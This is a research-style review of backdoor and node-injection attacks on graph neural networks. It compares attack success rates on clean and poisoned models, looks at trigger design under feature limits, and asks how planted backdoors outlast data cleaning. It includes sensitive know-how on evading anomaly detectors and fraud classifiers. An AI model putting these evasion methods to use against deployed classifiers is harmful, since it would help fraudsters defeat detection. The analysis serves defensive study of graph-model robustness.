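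*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* proves a more general result about degree. Take the $n$ neighbours that matter most to a node's prediction, and let $\gamma$ be the share of them that are trigger nodes. If $\gamma$ is below one half, the probability that the model outputs the target class is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\gamma\right)^2 \lVert W\mu_{t} - W\mu_{y}\rVert_2^2}{2 d S^2 \lVert W \rVert_2^2}\right)$$

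where $\mu_t$ and $\mu_y$ are the average features of the target class and the node's true class, $d$ is the number of features and $S$ is the largest absolute value that a feature can take. The bound falls exponentially as $n$ grows. It is far too loose to predict success rates, though. With Cora's 1,433 features, $S = 1$, class averages a distance of 1 apart, four important neighbours and no triggers at all, the bound still allows a probability above 99.9%. Ma and colleagues derive a bound of a similar form, by which nodes with many neighbours are more likely to have outputs close to their class's average. Both results support the direction of the effect but say little about its size.

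Hosts with mixed neighbourhoods are easier to flip. If one of the three neighbours in the example already has feature +1, the host starts at −0.5, and two capped trigger nodes raise its one-layer score to +0.21. A trigger of fixed size should therefore flip some nodes but not others, which would give a test-only ASR between the baseline rate and 100%.

### Trigger size and ordinary-looking features

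The three trigger nodes in the example each have their own edge to the host, whereas most published attacks use a single edge. With a single edge and a one-layer model, only the trigger node attached to the host can affect it. In a two-layer model, the other trigger nodes also affect the host, but only slightly. For example, attaching one trigger node to the host and two more to that node, all with feature 1, raises the score to −0.62, compared with −0.71 for one trigger node alone. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* that a trigger needs either many nodes or a few highly influential ones.

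The cap on features stands in for the in-distribution constraint, which Zhang and Dai define as a limit on each trigger's anomaly score. On PubMed, another citation network, they removed the 3% of samples that an autoencoder reconstructed worst. This cut the ASR of the full GTA and UGBA attacks from 86.6% and 92.3% to zero. The two SBA variants, whose features look ordinary, had an ASR of only 30% to 32% before the removal, and it barely changed. DPGBA satisfies the constraint. The part of its loss that pulls hosts towards the target class approximates by trial the solution that the equation above gives exactly.

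A trigger that is typical of the graph as a whole can still stand out beside its host. A node with feature +1 is a typical member of the target class, but its cosine similarity to a host with feature −1 is −1, the lowest possible. A defender who cuts edges between dissimilar nodes would disconnect every trigger in the example. Chen and colleagues show, for a simplified model, that the injected node has to be less similar to the host if the host has more edges, more similar neighbours or a more confident prediction. Hosts that are harder to flip would therefore need more conspicuous triggers.

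With only one feature, the attacker can't get around this, because a trigger similar to the host would have a negative feature and support the wrong class. With hundreds of features, a trigger could match its host on most of them and differ on the few that the model weights most heavily.

### Where the proof's assumptions fail

The proof assumes linear layers, features that can take any value, and an attacker who knows the graph around the host. All three assumptions are false in most real settings, but some matter more than others.

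Linearity is probably the least important. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the non-linear functions between GCN layers, which leaves the model

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^K X \Theta\right)$$

and found that accuracy did not suffer on many tasks. This makes a linear model a fair approximation for ordinary nodes, though it doesn't show that the two kinds of model react in the same way to extreme features. Chen and colleagues extend their own result to non-linear GNNs only on average, and under the assumption that every route through the network is active with the same probability.

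With unlimited features, however, a trigger exists for the usual two-layer GCN with ReLU too, as long as the model assigns some feature vector $y$ to the target class when it belongs to a node with no neighbours. Attach a trigger node with features $s \cdot y$ and increase the scale $s$. ReLU preserves positive scaling, so the trigger's contribution to the host's scores grows in proportion to $s$, while the contributions of the host and its real neighbours stay bounded. For a large enough $s$, the host gets the same prediction as the isolated node. (This assumes a model without bias terms, like the one given earlier.)

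Both arguments therefore assume that the attacker can make features as large as necessary, which many datasets don't allow. Cora's features, for example, record only whether a paper contains each word, so they have to be 0 or 1. In the worked example, if a word occurs in the host and all three of its neighbours but nowhere around the target-class node $i$, an exact match would require the trigger's entry for that word to be −2.75. For a word with the opposite pattern, the entry would have to be about 3.16.

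Binary features thus make exact imitation impossible, which weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it. The attacker only needs the target class to get the highest score, and a trigger can contain many words that the model associates with that class. However, a node with too many such words starts to look like an outlier. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had already degraded GNNs by injecting nodes with binary features.

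Backdoor research doesn't always restrict trigger features to binary values, which Cora's features have. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* tests on Cora and describes a step that makes the trigger's edges binary, but no such step for its features. Some success rates on Cora may therefore depend on triggers with feature values that no real paper could have.

Modern text embeddings allow fractions and negative numbers, but most possible vectors still don't correspond to any readable text. Lei and colleagues measured how much this matters for injection attacks on a clean GCN. On Cora, where they embedded each paper's text with a language model, the best attack that set embeddings directly cut accuracy from 87% to 31%. They then used an inversion model to turn the injected embeddings into text and embedded that text again, as a real defender would. Accuracy fell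 only to between about 66% and 77%. The new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of just 0.14 to the intended ones, or 0.67 when the attack was also designed to keep the intended embeddings close to those of real papers. Even then the text was incoherent. When a language model instead wrote readable papers designed to confuse the classifier, accuracy stayed above 80%. Any mistake counted as a success in these attacks, so forcing one particular class would presumably be harder. The embedding model also gives every vector a length of 1, so an attacker can't simply scale up a trigger.

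The attacker also needs a lot of information to use the equation. For a model with $K$ layers, they have to know the features and degrees of the nodes within $K$ steps of the host. Attackers in this literature can usually read the training graph, but the host may join the network later. For example, someone who runs a fraudulent account knows whom it pays, but probably not whom those accounts pay. Lei and colleagues add that attackers rarely know how the defender turns text into features. An exact match doesn't depend on the model's weights, but an attacker who can't achieve one has to work out which features the model relies on, usually with a surrogate model.

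Finally, the equation uses the GCN's weighting of neighbours. GAT learns its own weights, which may give the trigger more or less influence. GraphSAGE combines only a sample of each node's neighbours, so it may leave the trigger out. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* reports that models which sample nodes were slightly harder to backdoor, and attributes this to sampling diluting the trigger. A trigger calculated to push a GCN just past its decision boundary might well fail to change the prediction of a GAT or GraphSAGE model.

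## How strong backdoor triggers are against a clean model

Backdoor triggers can fool a clean model, but usually much less often than they fool a backdoored one. Two papers measured this directly, one for graph classification and one for node classification. When triggers were added only at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 5.4% to 52%, compared with 75% to 98% for the corresponding full attacks.

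### A random subgraph in graph classification

Zhang, Jia and colleagues measured all four rates in the two-by-two table. They used a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that sums the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. The random trigger was a fifth the size of an average graph, with 3 nodes for Bitcoin, 13 for Twitter and 15 for COLLAB. Each pair of trigger nodes had an 80% chance of being connected, while the average share of connected pairs in the datasets' own graphs ranged from 34% to 52%. For the backdoored model, they poisoned 5% of the training graphs.

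Each rate in the table is a percentage of the test graphs outside the target class. The last three columns, calculated from the paper's rates, show the two lifts in percentage points and the test-only lift as a share of the full attack's lift.

| | Baseline rate | Training-only rate | Test-only ASR | Full-attack ASR | Test-only lift | Full-attack lift | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
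| Bitcoin | 40 | 45 | 51 | 78 | 11 | 38 | 29% |
| Twitter | 19 | 28 | 24 | 82 | 5 | 63 | 8% |
| COLLAB | 25 | 37 | 52 | 75 | 27 | 50 | 54% |

The lifts for Bitcoin and Twitter were measured on only 110 and 245 test graphs outside the target class, so each is a net change of about 12 predictions. If the triggered and untriggered graphs were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points for Bitcoin and 4 for Twitter, so the trigger might have had no real effect. They were the same graphs, which normally makes the comparison more precise, but the gain depends on how many predictions changed in each direction, and the paper gives only the totals. COLLAB's lift of 27 points, measured on 866 graphs outside the target class, is far too large to be noise.

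Zhang, Jia and colleagues attribute the rise in attack success rate (ASR) from triggers added only at test time to lost accuracy. In COLLAB, 48% of the training graphs belonged to the target class. A model that guessed the class of each triggered graph at random, in proportion to class frequencies in training, would therefore have an ASR of 48%, close to the observed 52%.

That fits their explanation but doesn't establish it. The trigger replaces only about 4% of the possible connections in an average COLLAB graph, which seems like a small change to disrupt the model's predictions so thoroughly. A dense group of co-authors might instead be real evidence for one field of physics. Each node's only feature was its number of edges, so a dense patch changes the features as well as the structure. The control suggested earlier, with triggers on target-class graphs, would help decide between these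 explanations.

The four rates also show how much of the attack's effect depends on having triggers in both training and testing. On Twitter, triggers in training alone add 9 points to the baseline and triggers at test time alone add 5, but together they add 63. The 49 points beyond the sum of the separate effects are consistent with a planted association. The same calculation gives 22 points for Bitcoin and only 11 for COLLAB, where the two separate effects account for most of the full attack's effect.

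### An in-distribution trigger in node classification

That experiment used random triggers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested DPGBA's in-distribution triggers in a preliminary experiment for their defence, RIGBD. They removed the triggers from the training graph, trained a two-layer GCN on the result, and attached triggers to the test nodes. The ASR was 34.72% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv. The full attack in the same paper's main experiments reached 97.72% on Cora with 40 poisoned nodes and 95.63% on OGB-arxiv with 565.

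Removing the training triggers therefore lowered the ASR by 63 percentage points on Cora and 90 on OGB-arxiv. However, about one in three triggered nodes on Cora still ended up in the target class, compared with about one in 19 on OGB-arxiv.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute these successes to the triggers imitating target-class neighbours, but they did not compare DPGBA's triggers with anything else. If randomly chosen real nodes had produced the same ASR, imitation of the target class would not be the reason. A comparison with real nodes from the target class would also show how high an ASR ordinary neighbours can produce.

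Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the resulting dataset clean, so they presumably removed the poisoned nodes' false labels along with the triggers. If the 40 false labels on Cora had stayed, the model would probably have assigned more nodes to the target class even without a trigger.

The gap between the two datasets may be partly because OGB-arxiv has 40 classes and Cora has seven, so a node that a trigger pushes out of its own class could end up in any of 39 wrong classes on OGB-arxiv but only six on Cora. Another possible reason is that nodes in OGB-arxiv have more real neighbours, which dilute the trigger.

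DPGBA's triggers may also be poorer imitations of real nodes on OGB-arxiv. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan and Chen, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. On Cora, the average was 0.18 for clean nodes and 0.07 for DPGBA's trigger nodes. On OGB-arxiv, it was 0.83 for clean nodes and 0.09 for trigger nodes. Some gap is natural, since a trigger for the target class has to differ from a host in another class. But Liu and colleagues note that clean OGB-arxiv nodes have very similar features, so a trigger this unlike its neighbours probably doesn't look much like any real paper.

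### The missing baseline

To calculate how much of the full attack's lift survives on these two datasets, one needs a baseline rate $b$:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{test-only}} - b}{\text{ASR}_{\text{full}} - b}$$

Zhang, Lin and colleagues did not report how strong the triggers are against a clean model. Their reference value is one divided by the number of classes, which is 14.29% for Cora and 2.5% for OGB-arxiv. The test-only attack keeps 24% of the full attack's lift over these values on Cora and 3% on OGB-arxiv.

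A model that guesses at random would assign nodes to the target class at a rate of one divided by the number of classes, but a trained GCN does much better than random guessing. On Cora, it classifies about 84% of nodes correctly. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong classes, it would assign fewer than 3% of the nodes from other classes to the target class. On OGB-arxiv, where its accuracy is about 66%, it would assign fewer than 1% of them to the target class.

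A clean model's mistakes are spread unevenly across classes, so the baseline also depends on the attacker's target class. Liu and colleagues' results show how much it can vary, because the ASR that remains under SimGuard is roughly the baseline rate. The table compares this remaining ASR with random guessing and with the full DPGBA attack in the same paper, all in per cent.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Remainder, UGBA test | Remainder, DPGBA test | Full DPGBA attack |
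|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14.3 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 96.3 |
| PubMed | 33.3 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 95.0 |
| Flickr | 14.3 | 0.0 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| OGB-arxiv | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.6 |

In the Flickr row, the triggers added only about one point to the ASR. The ASR was 87.1%, but after SimGuard found and removed every trigger in the test graph, the model still assigned 86.1% of the same nodes to the target class. Comparing the ASR with random guessing instead would give a lift of 73 points. Liu and colleagues attribute the high rate after removal to the model's low accuracy on Flickr, about 46%. In the UGBA test on the same dataset, the rate after removal was zero, presumably because the target class was different.

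For Cora, a baseline of 5.8% would raise the share kept from 24% to 31%, and one of 0.9% would raise it to 35%. These baselines come from a different experiment, and the two papers may not have counted the same nodes. Liu and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 13 of 225 nodes and 2 of 230, but half of Cora's test nodes would be about 270, so they seem to have left out nodes that truly belong to the target class.

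Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe attaching triggers to half of the test nodes and don't mention excluding any. If they kept the target-class nodes, every correct prediction on those nodes counted as a success for the attacker. If those nodes made up a seventh of the total, the baseline would be about 17% and the share kept would be 22%.

So on Cora the test-only attack probably kept between a fifth and a third of the full attack's lift, or slightly more. On OGB-arxiv it kept only 3%, or 6% if the baseline is zero. The triggers there may even have had no effect, because a clean model could easily assign 5.4% of nodes to one of the larger classes without any trigger. With about 17,000 triggered nodes, the difference between 5.4% and 2.5% is too large to be sampling noise, but it could reflect the choice of class.

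### When triggered nodes influence one another

The usual test protocol attaches triggers to half of the test nodes at once, so a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node can also depend on triggers attached to its neighbours. Some attacks may therefore succeed only because of other nodes' triggers, which an attacker with a single fraudulent account would not have.

Chen, Li and colleagues studied this problem in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), using graphs with several types of nodes, such as authors, papers and fields of research. They first attached a trigger to one test node at a time, then to 1% of the test nodes at once, and so on up to 100%. At each step they went through the whole test set in batches and averaged the results. As the share of triggered nodes grew, the ASR rose steadily in some cases and fell steadily in others. They suggest that nearby triggers can reinforce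 one another or send conflicting signals, and they recommend testing one node at a time. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still attached triggers to half of the test nodes at once.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested backdoored models, but the same thing can happen with a clean one. In the earlier worked example, three trigger nodes raised the host's two-layer score only to −0.33, which left the prediction unchanged. If one of the host's three real neighbours also carries three trigger nodes, the score rises to −0.13. If two neighbours do, it rises to +0.07 and the model misclassifies the host. The attack on this host could therefore count as a success in a batch test, even though it would fail if the host were tested alone.

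The data split probably has a larger effect on Cora. Zhang, Lin and colleagues put the 20% of nodes set aside for testing in a separate graph. If the split is random, test nodes keep only about a fifth of their neighbours, so the average falls from 4 to 0.8 on Cora and from about 14 to 2.8 on OGB-arxiv. Many Cora hosts would then have no real neighbours, which would make them much easier to flip. In the one-layer example, a single trigger node with an ordinary feature value brings such a host exactly to the decision boundary, whereas a host with three neighbours only reaches −0.55.

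A real fraudulent account would normally keep all its neighbours when the payment company classifies it, so the 34.72% on Cora may overstate how well the same triggers would work in practice. To avoid this problem, the test node would have to keep its edges to the rest of the network. Testing one node at a time would only remove the influence of other triggers.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

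Direct measurements on clean models are scarce. The two figures from Zhang, Lin and colleagues seem to be the only ones for node classification, and they cover one attack, one type of GNN and two datasets. Later papers on defences mostly compare the ASR with and without the defence, which doesn't show how a clean model responds to the triggers. For example, Yang and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.55% for their defence, but it also trains the model not to associate the triggers it finds with the target class, so this is not the rate for an ordinary model trained on clean data.

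The detection results of Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about GTA and UGBA. One method they compared is an outlier detector that they applied only during training. On five datasets, it found every trigger node attached to a poisoned node. If the defender removed all of these nodes, the model was trained without triggers, and its test-time ASR should be close to a clean model's. The table gives that ASR in per cent.

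| Dataset | GTA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CiteSeer | 81.9 | 0.0 |
| PubMed | 97.2 | 15.5 |
| Flickr | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.4 | 15.5 |

If the results are taken at face value, some triggers work almost perfectly on a model that was never trained on them, and others don't work at all. One plausible explanation is that the model gives almost every triggered node the same label. This could happen with GTA's triggers on Cora, which are nearly all copies of one another, if their features are large enough. The ASR would then be near 100% if that label happened to be the target class and near zero otherwise.

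These numbers may be misleading, though, because the detector also flagged many real nodes and the defender may have kept the poisoned nodes' false labels. On a sixth dataset, Physics, the detector found none of UGBA's training triggers, yet the ASR fell from 100% to zero, so the detection results and the success rates may not come from the same runs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested this type of detector against GTA and UGBA on Cora and found ASRs of 0.04% and 0.03%, whereas Liu and colleagues found 100% for both. Yang and colleagues note that the detector can also be used at test time, and if Zhang, Lin and colleagues did so, that could explain the contradiction. Training a GCN on the original data and attaching each attack's triggers to the test nodes could settle the matter with little compute.

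Clean-label attacks provide weaker evidence in the other direction. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* used an explanation tool to find which nodes mattered most to a model's prediction for each poisoned node, and found that the triggers from existing attacks mattered less than the poisoned nodes' real neighbours. If these triggers have little influence on a model trained on them with the target label, they would presumably have little influence on a clean model either.

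### Why a stronger attack is possible

A test-only attacker may be able to exceed all of these figures, because these triggers were not designed for a clean model. The graph-classification experiment used an unoptimised trigger. Zhang and Dai tune DPGBA's generator against a surrogate that also learns from the poisoned nodes, so a pattern that the surrogate can easily learn is good enough, even if a clean model would ignore it. The term in DPGBA's loss that pulls triggered nodes towards the target class also helps against clean models, but it is only one of several.

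An attacker who expects the defender to remove every training trigger would train the surrogate on clean data and optimise the triggers against it. They would not need to keep the trigger small enough to go unnoticed in the training data, and could choose its size and position for each target. Both choices made a large difference in the full attack of Zhang, Jia and colleagues. On Twitter, raising the trigger's size from 20% to 30% of an average graph increased the ASR from 82% to 90%. With the 20% trigger, the ASR was 82% when they inserted it at randomly chosen nodes but only 28% at nodes that were already densely connected. They tested a clean model with only one trigger size and random positions.

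## How strong test-time attacks are when designed for a clean model

Node injection attacks show how much a test-only attacker gains from designing for a clean model. Like graph backdoors, they attach new nodes at test time, but the attacker optimises those nodes against a clean model or a surrogate for one. On Cora, a single injected node can make a clean GCN output a chosen label for about 76% of nodes. DPGBA's leftover triggers did so for about 35%, and the full backdoor attack did so for about 97%.

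### Goal, budget and knowledge

Let $f(G', v)$ be the trained model's prediction for node $v$ in the modified graph $G'$, and let $T$ be the set of nodes under attack. Most injection attacks accept any wrong label, so they maximise

$$\sum_{v \in T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(G', v) \neq y_v\right]$$

where $y_v$ is the true label. A targeted injection attack has the same goal as a backdoor and replaces the condition with $f(G', v) = y_t$. The model's weights stay fixed in both cases.

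The attacker also has a budget, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, write as

$$|V_I| \le \Delta, \qquad 1 \le d_u \le b, \qquad \min(X) \le x_{u,i} \le \max(X)$$

The first condition limits the number of injected nodes $V_I$, the second limits the number of edges $d_u$ of each injected node $u$, and the third keeps every feature value within the range of the real data. When features are binary, attackers usually also limit how many words an injected node may contain.

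Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker who has its parameters can compute directly how each feature changes the output. Without them, an attacker can train a surrogate, often on the victim's training data. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses a stricter setting, where the attacker must train the surrogate on only a small set of labelled test nodes. Other attackers send modified graphs to the model and read its class scores. *PEANUT* (2026) needs neither a surrogate nor repeated optimisation, but it needs the model's internal vectors for the nodes, which a deployed service may not reveal.

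### Attacks that accept any wrong label

Injecting one node with one edge is often enough to make a clean model misclassify a target node. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) optimised a separate injected node for each target and made a GCN misclassify 100% of nodes on Reddit (a network of posts), 98.6% on a network of Amazon products and 95.0% on CiteSeer. Each attack took about a second. They then trained a generator that produces an injected node for any target about 500 times faster and almost as successfully.

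The generator transferred well to other types of GNN only when features were continuous. On Reddit and the product network, nodes tuned against a GCN made two other types, GAT and APPNP, misclassify at least 94% of targets. On CiteSeer, whose features are binary, the misclassification rate fell from about 86% on the GCN to 36% on GAT and 29% on APPNP, where about 20% of predictions were wrong without any attack. A generator trained against GAT reached 74%, so much of the drop on GAT came from using a GCN as the surrogate.

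Other early work spread an attack budget over the whole graph. *TDGIA* (2021) reports that injecting nodes equal in number to 1% of the targets reduced the models' performance by 8.08%, compared with 3.7% for the best attack from a 2020 competition. Chen, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for injected nodes that look unlike their neighbours. Without the penalty, their attack barely affected the best of several defences based on neighbour similarity, which kept about 69% accuracy on OGB-arxiv. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy to 36%, below the 52% of a simple network that ignores edges.

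The 2025 attack of Liu, Huang and colleagues, called QUGIA, gets a similar effect by starting from a copy of the host's features and changing only a fixed number of them. Repeated queries show which changes work best. With injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, average accuracy on OGB-arxiv fell to 77.8% for three undefended models and 76.5% for three defended ones. The best surrogate-based attack left the undefended models at 88.1%. (These accuracies seem to start near 100%, presumably because they count only nodes that the model originally classified correctly.)

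*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) reports the strongest recent results with one injected node and one edge. Its attack, TIRBA, uses only the model's scores. It picks the class that the model ranks second for the target and steers the injected node's features towards the average for that class. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component, which fits the neighbour-mimicry explanation. The table gives the percentage of nodes that a GCN misclassified.

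| | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 19.8 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Random injection | 23.7 | 37.0 | 22.8 | 62.8 |
| TDGIA | 28.6 | 41.2 | 25.8 | 70.0 |
| TIRBA | 63.8 | 74.0 | 58.9 | 88.8 |

On PubMed, random injection already causes most of the damage, so the 88.8% there reflects the attack's design less than the 63.8% on Cora does. TIRBA also uses feature values between 0 and 1 rather than strictly binary ones, which may have helped it on Cora.

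### Attacks that force a chosen label

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide a fairer comparison with backdoors in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. They tried to move 1,000 test nodes into each class in turn, using one injected node with one edge and binary features. The injected node could contain no more words than the real paper with the most words. Their attack, G²-SNIA, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that adds one word at a time and is rewarded when the target class becomes more likely.

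The table gives the ASR on Cora as a percentage, averaged over the seven target classes. GCNII is a deeper variant of the GCN and feeds each node's original features back in at every layer, which may be why attacks succeed less often against it.

| How the attacker chose the injected node's features | GCN | GCNII |
|---|---|---|
| No injected node (baseline rate) | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Copied from a random real node that the model puts in the target class | 21.0 | 18.5 |
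| Most common words among nodes in the target class | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| Optimised against a surrogate | 75.4 | 47.3 |
| G²-SNIA, using queries | 76.0 | 54.8 |
| Optimised with the victim model's parameters | 76.4 | 54.8 |

The second row tests an ordinary neighbour from the target class, a comparison that the DPGBA experiment lacked. This neighbour adds only about 7 points to the baseline on a GCN, so imitating a typical neighbour is a weak attack. Selecting the class's most common words adds 27 points, and selecting the words that the model relies on adds about 61.

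The baseline is exactly one in seven because these averages include nodes that the model already assigned to the target class. If all those nodes stayed in that class, G²-SNIA moved about 72% of the other nodes into it on the GCN. Success also depended heavily on the target class, ranging from 16.8% to 83.5% on GCNII, so an attacker who needs one particular label may do much worse than the average.

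Queries made little difference on the GCN, where the surrogate was already a good match, but added 7 points on GCNII. For a GCN on CiteSeer, Chen, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the agent needed about 21 attempts per combination of node and label to overtake the surrogate-based attacks. Each attempt adds 54 words and checks the score after each one, so the total is more than 1,000 queries per combination. The surrogate also had an advantage because it was trained on the same labelled nodes as the victim model.

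### One injected node for every host

An attacker can reuse a trigger without poisoning the training data. In *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022) designed one node per target class that an attacker can attach to any host node. They call this a backdoor, but it is a test-only attack because it changes neither the training data nor the model.

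Their simplest method ignores the ReLU between the two layers of a GCN. The two weight matrices then combine into one, $\tilde{W} = W^{(0)} W^{(1)}$, whose entry $\tilde{W}_{ic}$ measures how strongly word $i$ supports class $c$. For target class $t$, each word gets the score

$$a_i = \sum_{c} \left(\tilde{W}_{it} - \tilde{W}_{ic}\right)$$

and the trigger node contains the $q$ words with the highest scores. The host's position in the graph determines how much weight the trigger node has, but this weight multiplies every word equally. The ranking of the words is therefore the same for all hosts, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the host's neighbourhood. The method maximises the average lead over the other classes, however, so one strong rival class can still win.

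With access to the model's parameters, this trigger achieved an average ASR on Cora of 85% using 50 words and 95% using 100. With a surrogate that differed from the victim in its initial weights, data split and layers, the averages were 76% and 89%. For the hardest class, the rates were only 45% and 71%. These triggers are conspicuous because the average Cora paper contains only about 18 dictionary words. Chen, Peng and colleagues tested only GCNs, so it is unclear how well the triggers would transfer to GAT or GraphSAGE.

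Extra edges also make the attack more successful. In another test on Cora, Chen, Peng and colleagues linked the trigger node to the host's neighbours as well as to the host. Success rose from 46–60% to 66–87%, depending on the target class. This requires more access. For example, a fraudster may be able to link a new account to their existing one, but not to every account the existing one deals with.

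### Planted triggers taken from a clean surrogate

Yang, De Vel and colleagues (2022), in *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack*, combine the two approaches. Their attack, TRAP, plants a backdoor for graph classification, but it designs the triggers as if to fool a clean model. The attacker first trains a surrogate GCN on clean graphs. For a graph outside the target class, they compute how the loss for the target label would change with each possible edge, and score every pair of nodes by

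$$S(u,v) = \nabla_{uv} \cdot (2a_{uv} - 1)$$

where $\nabla_{uv}$ is the gradient of that loss and $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. A high score means that deleting an existing edge, or adding a missing one, should make the target label more likely. The attacker changes the five highest-scoring pairs, gives the graph the target label and adds it to the training data. At test time they change new graphs in the same way.

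With about 5% of the training data poisoned, the full attack's success rate on a GCN ranged from 72% to 96% on four datasets. On GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE, it ranged from 56% to 100%. Yang, De Vel and colleagues compare their triggers to adversarial examples, inputs that fool a finished model, and suggest that this similarity is why the attack transfers.

That explanation implies that the triggers should already fool some clean models, but the paper doesn't report the ASR on any. At 1%, the lowest poisoning rate it tests, the ASR on FRANKENSTEIN, a two-class dataset of molecules, was about 60% on the GCN and 95% on the GIN. At 7%, it was 96% and 100%. Poisoning therefore helped against the GCN. The GIN may have learned the pattern from a few dozen poisoned graphs, or it may have been vulnerable from the start.

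A clean GCN classified only 67% of FRANKENSTEIN's graphs correctly. If its mistakes were equally common in both classes, about a third of the graphs would count as successful attacks even without a trigger. Training the same models with no poisoned graphs would give the missing baseline.

### What planting a backdoor adds

On Cora, the full DPGBA attack has an ASR of about 97%, while targeted injection reaches about 76% with a realistic number of words. The real advantage of planting a backdoor in a GCN may well be smaller than this 21-point gap, because several differences in the experiments favour the backdoor. Its trigger can have three nodes instead of one, and the trigger's features may not be strictly binary. The usual backdoor test also separates test nodes from most of their real neighbours, whereas the injection experiments keep the whole graph. One difference favours injection,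 since G²-SNIA can query the victim model and backdoor attackers usually can't.

A backdoor's advantage over a test-only attack is probably larger when the attacker knows less about the model. A test-only attacker has to guess which features the finished model relies on, and a wrong guess weakens the attack considerably, as the CiteSeer results show. In a backdoor attack, whatever model the victim chooses learns to rely on the trigger from the poisoned nodes. UGBA's triggers, for example, came from a GCN surrogate but averaged an ASR of about 97% over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT on OGB-arxiv. Planting a trigger in training also lets the attacker use more ordinary features, since the trigger only needs to be recognisable and doesn't have to outweigh the host's real neighbours by itself.

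We can't tell from the untargeted results how large this advantage is. With many classes, causing any wrong label is easier than causing a chosen one, so the near-perfect rates on Reddit and the product network are weak evidence of how often an attacker could get the label they want. With two classes, as in the fraud example, the two goals are the same for inputs outside the target class.

A backdoor attacker needs access to the training data before the model is trained, and usually some control over labels. They also have to choose the target class in advance, and their attack leaves evidence that a defender can find. A test-only attacker can choose a different class for each host and leaves nothing in the training data to clean up. However, they need a good surrogate model or many queries, and may have to start again if the victim model is retrained.

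An attacker who loses a planted backdoor to data cleaning can switch to triggers designed for a clean model, which on Cora would probably recover much of the lost success. A fraudster trying to get a hundred accounts past the model could still have around twenty more rejected than with the planted backdoor, and each rejection might draw attention to the other accounts. Poisoning the training data may not be worth the effort for someone with only one or two accounts.

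## Why a planted backdoor can outlast data cleaning

Data cleaning often leaves the defender with a model that still has a backdoor, so the attacker's trigger doesn't have to fool a clean model. Cleaning can miss some triggers, and a few remaining ones may be enough to teach the model the backdoor. The backdoor may also come from a pretrained encoder or another downloaded component, which cleaning the training data doesn't change.

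### How much partial removal achieves

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested partial trigger removal on OGB-arxiv, where the DPGBA attack had poisoned 565 nodes. At the weakest setting they tried, their detector found about 17.4% of these nodes. They deleted those triggers and trained an ordinary GNN on the remaining data. The attack success rate was still around 80%, compared with 95.63% without any defence.

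About 467 poisoned nodes remained, so an attack success rate as high as 80% is not very surprising. However, Zhang, Lin and colleagues believe that their detector finds the most effective triggers first. If so, the weaker triggers produced that rate.

Experiments that vary the attacker's budget better indicate what more thorough cleaning would achieve. Dai and colleagues poisoned different numbers of nodes on OGB-arxiv and measured the attack success rate (ASR) against GraphSAGE. In the second row of the table, the smaller budgets represent what remains after a defender has deleted some of an original 2,400 poisoned nodes. ASRs are in per cent.

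| Poisoned nodes | 80 | 240 | 400 | 800 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent share removed | 97% | 90% | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| SBA-Samp | 0.06 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 34.5 | 75.5 |
| SBA-Gen | 0.08 | 18.1 | 32.1 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
| GTA | 37.4 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 82.7 | 94.8 |

Removing 90% of the triggers would nearly stop SBA-Samp but leave GTA with an attack success rate of about 62%. This is only a rough guide, because an attacker can tune the triggers to each budget and cleaning doesn't remove a random sample.

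UGBA needs even fewer poisoned nodes. It reached an attack success rate of about 97% with 160 poisoned nodes, and Dai and colleagues found that its lead over the older attacks was largest when the fewest nodes were poisoned. When they chose the nodes at random instead of by UGBA's method, the success rate was lower and varied more between runs.

On Cora, the number of poisoned nodes hardly affects the undefended attack success rate (ASR) within the range that Liu and colleagues tested. The table gives this rate in per cent.

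| Poisoned nodes | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| DPGBA | 95.2 | 86.5 | 92.9 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

A defender who found 150 of 160 UGBA triggers, leaving 10, would probably have gained nothing. In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, $g(k)$ is almost flat from $k = 10$ upwards, and cleaning only helps once it lowers $k$ to the steep part of the curve. These results don't show where that part begins.

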